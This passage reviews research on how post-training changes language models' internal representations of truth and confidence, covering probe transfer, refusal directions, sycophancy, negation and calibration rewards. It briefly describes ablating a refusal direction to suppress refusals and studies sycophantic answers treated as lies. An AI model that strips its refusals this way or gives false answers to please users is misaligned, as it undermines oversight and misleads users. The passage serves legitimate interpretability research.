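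The chat model therefore still responds to a direction learned in pretraining, at least when it labels statements. It is still unclear what the direction represents, because Marks and Tegmark could also flip many labels with a direction they trained only on likely and unlikely text.

### A direction that does change

Du and colleagues ran a similar test on refusal to rule out the possibility that directions always transfer between a base model and its chat version, which would have made the truth result uninformative. They took the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then either removed that direction from the activations to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows how often the Llama instruct model opened its reply with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

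| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. It had more effect on the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, although removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. We would expect post-training to change how a model represents refusal more than how it represents truth, since developers teach a model what to refuse, whereas tracking which statements are true is already useful in pretraining.

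Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use. The researchers copied activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one and recorded where this made the model more likely to answer TRUE. The maps of these locations for Llama's base and chat versions had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model almost always worked when copied into a chat model, but copying in the other direction often failed.

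### Sycophantic answers

Du and colleagues used impersonal statements, with no user who wanted a particular answer. Ying and colleagues studied a wider range of cases, starting with five kinds of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

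One paper proposes that truth directions form a spectrum, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one. To find the general directions, the researchers trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction alone had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that classified one domain well but were close to chance on the rest. Both kinds can therefore exist in the same model, and a probe trained on a single dataset may combine them.

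Domain-specific directions worked better for steering than the general direction did. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type by about 5% on average (0.05 in log ratio) on factual questions, while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log ratio). Du and colleagues' steering worked much better, but their task was to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, which is closer to what a truth probe measures than recalling an answer is.

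The comparison between base and chat models concerns sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine to find its original answers. They then asked each question again after a biography of an expert who favoured one option. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the expert had favoured the model's original answer and the model had kept it.

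Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements identified sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained directly on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 in the 70B chat model. The information needed to identify these answers was therefore still present, but mostly not along the direction that separates ordinary true statements from false ones.

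To compare the directions themselves, they used a form of cosine similarity that takes account of how the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Plain cosine similarity omits $\Sigma$, so it weights all dimensions equally, regardless of how much the activations vary along them.

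Plain cosine similarity can mislead, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the activations have uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are $w_A=(1,5)$ and $w_B=(1,-5)$. Their plain cosine similarity is −0.92, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But almost all the variation in their scores comes from the first dimension, where their weights are equal, and the similarity is 0.995 when each dimension is weighted by its variance.

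Real activations have the same problem on a larger scale. The activations Ying and colleagues studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100. Plain cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where probes transferred almost perfectly. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance across pairs of datasets, while the weighted version explained 98%. By both measures, the sycophancy direction was closer to the other truth directions in base models than in chat models.

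This result is uncertain evidence about post-training, because Ying and colleagues sampled the sycophantic answers from the model under study but do not spell out how they did this for base models. If each model generated its own answers, the base and chat versions gave sycophantic answers to different questions, and the chat model's cases may have been harder to classify. If the base models were given the chat models' answers, the chat models processed their own words while the base models processed another model's.

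Base and instruct models may also interpret the same prompt differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the two on similar questions, but reworded the user's opinion for the base model. The phrase "I believe the answer is…" assumes that "I" is a user addressing an assistant, a convention models learn in post-training. With the new wording, the base model already had the mechanism that leads to agreement. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged but amplified the components that carry the stated opinion. The average effect of the ten strongest early ones rose from 0.051 to 0.116.

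It is also unclear whether all the sycophantic answers are lies. A physics professor's stated opinion is some evidence about a physics question, and the 70B chat model changed its answer less often when it had been confident or correct, as a sensible person would. If the chat model had come to favour the expert's answer, a probe that rated that answer true would be working properly. The low AUROC could then reflect greater trust in users, or a better grasp of who is speaking, rather than a separate representation of lying.

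The result also depends on how the probe is fitted. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the difference appeared only after Ying and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large probe weights. The pattern in Llama is suggestive, but comparing the base and chat models on identical answers, with a prompt that both can follow, would give better evidence.

### Changes around the truth direction

Post-training might leave the truth direction in place but change what influences a model's position along it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found a small but clear case of this in OLMo 2 32B, an open model with checkpoints released from each stage of training. They gave the model political claims that fact-checkers had rated and varied the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant, while keeping the rest of the profile unchanged.

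When the poster had a lower-status job, the base model was slightly more likely to call a claim true, and the final model was slightly more likely to call it false. The total shift was less than one percentage point, but it held up on 400 new claims for which the researchers had fixed their predictions in advance. A probe could identify the job with nearly 100% accuracy at every stage, so the shift did not happen just because the model began to encode the job during training.

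The relation between status and truth changed during post-training. In the later layers of the base model, the direction for a lower-status job pointed partly away from the direction for "false", with a cosine similarity of −0.24. This relation disappeared at SFT. Adding the status direction to the activations pushed the base model towards "true" and the SFT model towards "false", and the push towards "false" grew during later training. The truth directions strongly influenced the answers of both the base model and the final model.

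The change also depended on the post-training recipe. It appeared in a 70B model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe but not in Meta's own chat model, although both started from the same version of Llama 3.1. A difference between one base model and one chat model may therefore come from a particular dataset rather than from post-training in general.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also suggests that SFT reorganises a model's internals more than other post-training stages do. SFT moved directions associated with particular behaviours further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, while DPO often changed behaviour but preserved more of the existing structure. But in the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the large calibration error appeared after DPO. The stage that changes representations most may therefore not be the one that most distorts answer probabilities,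 though these studies used different models and measures.

Honesty may become easier or harder to steer even when the truth direction stays stable. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applied its self-supervised method for steering honesty to successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. On the branch for the ordinary instruct model, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. On the branch for reasoning models, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4 over the same stages. Du and colleagues steered judgements about simple statements, which is a narrower task than making a model behave honestly, so both results can be right.

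The same distinction helps reconcile the results of Du and colleagues with those of Ying and colleagues. Post-training could preserve a direction for impersonal facts while changing how the model represents answers it gives to please someone. A probe trained on the base model would then transfer well to statements about cities but poorly to sycophantic replies. It would still be unclear whether the preserved direction tracks truth or only something that usually accompanies it.

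### Negated statements

A pure likelihood signal could also pass a transfer test if post-training preserved it. This is a particular concern for the Spanish translations, because truth and log probability almost coincided on them in an earlier Llama. The base probe scored 98.9% on these translations in both Llama chat models. Negated statements would have been a better test, but Du and colleagues did not include their negated versions of the city and translation datasets in the six tests of probe transfer, although they used them to locate factual knowledge.

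*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes handle negation in matched pairs of base and chat models. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. Each probe was trained and tested on the same model, so the results don't show whether probes transfer between models. The table shows how many topics the probes did better than chance on.

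| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Model size and generation made much more difference than post-training, which fits the idea that pretraining builds most of the truth signal. But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low standard, so the chat models could have improved considerably without changing the number of successful topics.

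The choice of layer is a particular concern for Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities in the instruct version and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation and one that does not each accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth. The direction that does not reverse became dominant only in later layers.

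Du and colleagues found their Llama direction at layer 12 and trained it only on datasets without systematic negation, so it may combine truth with the association between a subject and its attribute. Post-training could preserve this mixture perfectly and produce the same transfer results.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes negated statements and covers 16 base and chat models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. However, the main results in the version accepted for EMNLP 2026 are averaged over all the models, base and chat together, so they are evidence about probes in general but not about post-training.

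The study's results raise another problem for transfer tests. Besides true and false statements, the study used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model cannot have learned to be either true or false. Difference-in-means probes, the kind Du and colleagues used, often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with a statistical procedure that allowed them to abstain. A low score may therefore mean that a statement is unfamiliar rather than false, and a probe that measured familiarity could transfer between models as well as one that measured truth.

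Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, report that instruction-tuned models respond more consistently to negation. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as stereotypes, and in some pairs one statement was the negation of the other. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a probe without labels, requiring its scores for the two versions to sum to about one and discouraging scores near one half. They then calculated a contradiction index:

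$$CI=p(\text{safe, yes})\,p(\text{harmful, yes})+p(\text{safe, no})\,p(\text{harmful, no})$$

The index is high when the probe scores imply agreement with both the safe and the harmful statement, or rejection of both. For example, it is 0.77 when the scores for agreeing with the safe and harmful statements are 0.85 and 0.88, and 0.20 when they are 0.92 and 0.14. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma had lower index values than the base versions, and their results varied less.

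This improvement fits the credence hypothesis, which predicts that confidence in a claim and in its denial will sum to about one, but part of it could come from scores becoming more extreme, which also lowers the index. Scores of 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its denial give an index of 0.42, while scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10, even though both pairs sum to one. A separate measure of whether agreement with one statement matches rejection of the other also improved, and more extreme scores explain that less easily.

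A more basic limitation is that the statements differ in harmfulness rather than factual truth. Developers train chat models to recognise and avoid harmful claims, so we would expect these models to represent that difference more clearly. The training may not have changed how they treat ordinary factual claims, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

### A regression on truth and likelihood

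A better test would measure how much a probe's scores depend on truth and how much on text likelihood, then compare the two at each stage of training. For statement $i$ and model version $m$, one could fit

$$s_{im}=a_m+b_mT_i+c_mL_i+d_mN_i+\varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $s_{im}$ is the probe's score before the squeezing function, $T_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, $L_i$ is the statement's log probability, and $N_i$ is 1 if the statement contains a negation. The coefficient $b_m$ measures the effect of truth with likelihood held fixed, and $c_m$ measures the effect of likelihood with truth held fixed. The last term, $\varepsilon_{im}$, covers everything else.

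A made-up example shows how this could reveal a change that an ordinary transfer test misses. The example treats likelihood as either high or low and leaves out the negation term to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Statement | Truth | Likelihood | Score in base model | Score in chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | True | High | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | True | Low | 0.5 | 0.8 |
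| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" | False | High | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "The city of Paris is in Australia" | False | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The regression gives a truth coefficient of 0.3 and a likelihood coefficient of 0.4 in the base model, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 in the chat model. A test that used only the first and last statements would find no difference between the models. The credence hypothesis predicts this kind of change in the coefficients, while the style hypothesis predicts that their balance should stay about the same.

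The regression needs statements for which truth and likelihood come apart. If their correlation is $r$, and we set the negation term aside, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 for Spanish translations, which makes this factor about 10 and the standard errors more than three times as large as they would be with no correlation. They found a correlation of 0.85 for cities, which gives a factor of 3.6. Combining affirmative and negated statements can bring the overall correlation close to zero, because it is positive for affirmative statements and negative for negated ones.

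Negation alone can't separate truth from popular opinion, so the test should also include common misconceptions and little-known truths. A survey could measure the share of people who accept each statement, and the regression could include that share as another variable. Statements about invented places like Staakess would help show whether a low score means "false" or just "unfamiliar".

Post-training changes the probabilities that a model gives to text, so $c_m$ might differ between models only because $L_i$ changed. Taking every $L_i$ from the base model avoids this problem, and repeating the analysis with each model's own probabilities would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice. The statements should also be similar in length, because longer statements have lower probabilities.

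Raw coefficients are not directly comparable between models either. If post-training doubled the spread of the probe's scores, both $b_m$ and $c_m$ would double, but their relative importance would stay the same. Comparing models therefore requires putting the scores on a common scale or using the ratio of the coefficients.

Some change is likely anyway, because training alters how a model reacts to many things unrelated to truth. In their study of answers, AlDahoul and Zaki accounted for this by measuring how the effects of details such as a poster's star sign and favourite colour changed between the base and final models. They counted a change in the effect of a poster's job only if it exceeded this background change. A regression on probe scores could use the same check.

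### Prompts, layers and refitting

Even a well-designed regression could give a false result if the comparison changes something besides the training, such as the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare statements with probes on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular within the same instruct model. Plain cosine similarity can exaggerate such a difference, but ranking accuracy also dropped sharply at some layers when they applied a probe trained on one format to the other.

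If researchers test a base model on bare statements and a chat model on questions in its usual chat format, the prompts alone could produce a large difference between the models. Giving both models the same text removes this problem, but a chat model may treat a bare statement as an incomplete request, and a base model may treat a chat transcript as a page from a website. The best approach is to test both models in both formats and see whether the difference persists.

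Layer choice can mislead in a similar way. Ying and colleagues found that probes performed best at the same intermediate layer in each base model and its chat version, but that performance fell more steeply in the base model's later layers. Comparing the models only at a late layer would suggest that post-training had created a much better truth signal, when the base model already had a similar one a few layers earlier. Choosing the best layer separately for each model could hide a real shift in where the signal appears. Reporting results from every layer would avoid both errors.

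Researchers also have to decide whether to refit the probe for each model. A refitted probe finds whichever direction best separates statements labelled true from those labelled false, so it can score equally well in two models that represent truth differently. Refitting on statements where truth and likelihood diverge also favours directions that ignore likelihood, which could hide a difference in how the original direction behaves. A frozen probe uses the same direction in every model, but it may fail because the representation has rotated or because its cut-off no longer suits the activations.

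A higher score from a refitted probe also does not mean that training created new information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well probes could recover a state described earlier in the prompt, which is a different task from judging truth. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. The paper cautions that this does not show which stage formed the representation, because SFT might only have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

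For the regression, one could train a probe on ordinary affirmative statements in the base model, freeze it, and apply it to every later version. One could also train a new probe on the same statements in each version, then test both probes on the statements where truth and likelihood diverge. If only the frozen probe depended more on truth in the chat model than in the base model, the activations would have changed along the old direction. If only the new probe did, training on the same statements would now produce a different direction, which the frozen probe could not reveal.

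## Whether the internal signal still carries degrees of confidence

A credence comes in degrees, so a signal that only separates true from false is not a credence. Post-training leaves the truth direction for simple facts largely intact, but the transfer tests that showed this measured only which side of a cut-off each statement fell on, not degrees of confidence. On factual questions, a post-trained model's activations still distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance, usually more accurately than the model's stated confidence does. However, this signal is better at identifying questions the model can answer than at judging a particular answer, and the main studies did not compare post-trained models with their base versions.

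### Confidence probes

To measure graded confidence, researchers train a different kind of probe, a *confidence probe*. They mark a model's answers to many questions as right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict these marks from the model's activations. The probe estimates the probability that the model's answer is right, so researchers can measure its ECE directly.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two reasoning models (chat models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer). Each model answered each question ten times, with 1,000 questions from each of four collections, and stated its confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 100. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the final answer, after the chain of thought. The researchers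 trained it on answers to 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to the other collections. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Answers that were right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

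The result on EntityQuestions is the most informative. A probe that had learned only the share of right answers in the training data, 73.5%, would give every answer a score of 0.735 and have an ECE of 0.468 on EntityQuestions. The actual probe gave lower scores on these harder questions, though it had seen no labelled examples of them. It also separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.913.

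The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that scored every answer zero would have an ECE of only 0.066. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

Probes are not always better calibrated than simpler measures. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two kinds of probe had expected calibration errors of 0.141 and 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the frequency of an answer among repeated samples. A probe takes less compute because it needs only one response, but it may capture much the same information.

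### Confidence before reasoning

Activations at the end of a chain of thought might only summarise what the model has just written, including any doubts it expressed. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, therefore also looked for confidence in earlier activations. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model reads a question, usually with some news articles, then reasons and states an answer with a probability.

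On ten attempts at each of 302 questions, a probe that read the activations late in the reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The two ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the stated confidence was too high. Answers stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe's advantage in ECE was larger in two models without this forecasting training, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287 for stated confidence) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

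Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question have the same activations at that point, so these probes can distinguish only between questions.

The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately, with its reasoning left empty. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning. The immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions.

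Next, they measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible immediate answers. The immediate answer was right about 54% of the time in the third of questions with the least spread, 35% in the middle third and 9% in the third with the most. This model's answer probabilities therefore still carry degrees of confidence, but they don't match how often its answers are right. Even when nearly all the probability was on one answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time, as we would expect if training had concentrated probability on fewer answers.

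A credence should also respond to evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, or added a fabricated one, and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the stated probability. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions agreed in 84% of cases. When they removed an article, changes in the written reasoning matched changes in the stated probability much less closely, with a correlation of 0.22. In the 107 cases where the stated probability changed but the reasoning did not, the probe's score still moved in the same direction as the stated probability 79% of the time.

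However, the probe may be detecting only whether the prompt seems to contain an answer. That could be enough for it to do well, because the 8B forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer and only 26–33% of the time otherwise. Such a signal would be a sensible basis for confidence, but it is much narrower than an assessment of how probable the event is.

### What a probe learns from its labels

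More generally, a calibrated probe may not be evidence of a calibrated model. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early base models, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate in every case, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on one set and by more than 20 on another. Liu and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets.

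They also pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had seen none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers did better than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and worse by 1.7 points on the third.

The mathematics of probe training makes the problem worse. A logistic-regression probe gives answer $i$ the score $p_i=\sigma(w^\top h_i+b)$, where $h_i$ is the activation, and training minimises

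$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the minimum, the slope with respect to $b$ must be zero, which means that

$$\sum_i(p_i-y_i)=0$$

The average score therefore equals the share of right answers in the training data, whatever the activations contain. If we replaced the activations with random numbers, a well-fitted probe would give almost every answer this average score. On new questions from the same source, its ECE would be close to zero and its AUROC close to 0.5. So a low ECE on questions from the same source as the training data comes partly from the labels.

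The fairest control is to recalibrate the model's stated confidence using the same labels as the probe. Xi and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which fits the best increasing function from stated confidence to the probability of being right. On TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE for Qwen3-14B to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's 0.015, so the labels can explain all of the probe's advantage there. On the other three datasets, the recalibrated confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

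A second control used each response's length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probabilities. It had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.332 elsewhere. The activations must therefore contain information about unfamiliar questions that these features lack.

Sarfati and colleagues ran two other common controls in their mathematics experiments, training probes on random labels and on shuffled activations. Both kinds of probe ranked answers at about chance. This makes it unlikely that the real probe found a pattern by accident, but it does not show whether that probe is calibrated because, as they note, a probe near chance can easily have a low ECE.

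Another method needs no correctness labels. Tan and colleagues trained a small projection to map a chat model's final-layer activations to its base model's activations on the same text, then used the base model's output layer to compute a confidence. They report that this keeps the base model's calibration advantage. Since the projection's only input is the chat model's activations, those activations must still contain the information in some form. But the projection could be reconstructing what the base model would do instead of reading a confidence that the chat model uses.

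Researchers could also test whether a different model's activations on the same questions predict Qwen3-14B's errors equally well. If they did, the probe would be measuring general difficulty rather than Qwen3-14B's own confidence. To learn what post-training does, researchers could train a confidence probe on the base model and apply it without retraining it after each later stage, as with truth probes. The model would have to answer the same questions at every stage, and the analysis would have to account for changes in which questions it answered correctly.

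### Questions and answers

A credence is a degree of confidence in a particular proposition, but confidence probes mostly distinguish questions a model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Xi and colleagues tested how well probes separated right from wrong answers to the same question, using questions that a model had answered both ways. The AUROC, measured separately for each question, was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than using the frequency of each answer. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common one.

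The probe also fails on firmly held misconceptions. In a multiple-choice experiment, the researchers asked each question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was 0.67. If a model consistently said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the probe could give that answer a fairly high score. The most overconfident measure in the comparison did worse, at 0.89, but a probe that detected that these answers were false would score them well below 0.5.

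### A claim that training erases uncertainty

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argue that some kinds of post-training remove information about uncertainty from a model's activations. They compared reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled ten answers and measured confidence as the share that agreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning. It also rose in two models that had only SFT, from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 in a 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

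These figures suggest that the choice of training stages matters, but they come from only four models, which also differed in their data and starting points. The figures also cover only the models' answers. To examine the activations, Yao and colleagues trained probes on those at the last token of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They tested the probes on a held-out 20% of the samples and reported that accuracy fell after SFT alone or reinforcement learning alone.

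The published probe accuracies are almost identical to a different set of numbers in the same paper, the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning model | Training | "Probe accuracy", earlier → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy, earlier → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 68.1% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 61.1% → 65.1% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
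| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5% → 34.4% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9% → 15.5% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 63.2% → 47.2% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All five probe accuracies for the reasoning models match the models' own accuracy to the decimal place, as do four of the five for the earlier models. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. A probe that predicted "correct" for every question, and so carried no information about uncertainty, would also have an accuracy equal to the model's. But its accuracy on a random fifth of the questions would be unlikely to match the full-set figure exactly nine times.

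The 15.5% figure for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is implausible in its own right. The probe chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. If the model answered only 15.5% of the test questions correctly, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right 84.5% of the time, and a trained probe should do at least roughly that well.

The table as printed therefore cannot support the claim that training erased uncertainty, and there seems to be no corrected version. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still cites Yao and colleagues for the broader view that hallucinations in reasoning models come from a mismatch between uncertainty and accuracy. The ECE results give that view some support, but they don't show whether the uncertainty is missing from the activations or is present there and doesn't reach the output.

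At least Qwen3-14B fits the second possibility. It had the largest rise in ECE in Yao and colleagues' comparison, yet Xi and colleagues found a probe in it that had an ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA.

### Between the middle layers and the output

If the activations track confidence but the output is overconfident, the problem may arise late in the network. Xi and colleagues' probes worked best about 60–65% of the way through the layers, and their performance on unfamiliar questions declined towards the output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern: confidence was easiest to read in roughly layers 16 to 24, and calibration often deteriorated in the last layers. Without matching measurements on base models, it is unclear whether post-training caused this decline.

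*Entropy neurons* are an obvious suspect. These are units in the last layer that make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first, much as a temperature setting does. They have large output weights but push all the token scores by similar amounts, and they affect confidence through layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. To find them, Du and colleagues computed

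$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\|W_U\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

for each neuron, where $w$ is its vector of output weights, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and $\|W_U\|$ is the length of each row of that matrix. A low value means that the neuron hardly favours any token over another. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, they selected the ten with the lowest values.

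The base and post-trained models largely shared the same entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weights relative to their LogitVar. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. The similar weights make it unlikely that post-training rewired these neurons, but a neuron with unchanged weights could still have a different effect if changes elsewhere in the network altered how strongly it fires.

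### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence directly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that this often worked better than answer probabilities in the chat models of the time. They estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question and compared them with the models' stated confidence. Under one of their most effective prompts, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the most probable guess was used as the answer. Each cell in the table gives the ECE of the answer probability, then that of the stated confidence under this prompt. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared errors, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

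| Chat model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Asking for several guesses probably helped because it made the models consider alternatives. With a single guess, GPT-4's error on SciQ fell only to 0.201. A chain of thought did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

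Later results are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked models for their confidence in three ways, and the chat models were significantly worse calibrated than their base versions with all three. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence was still better calibrated than the average probability of the answer's tokens, but both were badly overconfident. They suggest that stated confidence tracks a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. If so, rescaling stated confidence cannot fully correct it.

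### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks ignores stated confidence, so it gives a model no reason to state it accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

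$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose that the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only if $q=p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 0.6, but only about 0.24 if it states 0.95. The remaining term, $p^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

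A logarithmic penalty would also make accurate reporting optimal for any given answer, but it could reward deliberate mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes this to the penalty having no upper limit. If the score is one point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. An answer that the model knows to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest 50% answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0.

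Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under rewards of this kind, with a bounded penalty, is both accurate and calibrated, though real models may fall short. They also found that their method improved calibration where ordinary reinforcement learning harmed it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward. Sarfati and colleagues studied a forecasting model whose prompts describe this reward, lowered by one point. When that model stated a confidence above 0.5, it was still overconfident.

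*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with the Brier-based reward lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model could also get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy for every answer, but here that would give a Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better). The trained model scored 0.166, down from 0.504 before training, so it tended to state higher confidence when its answer was correct.

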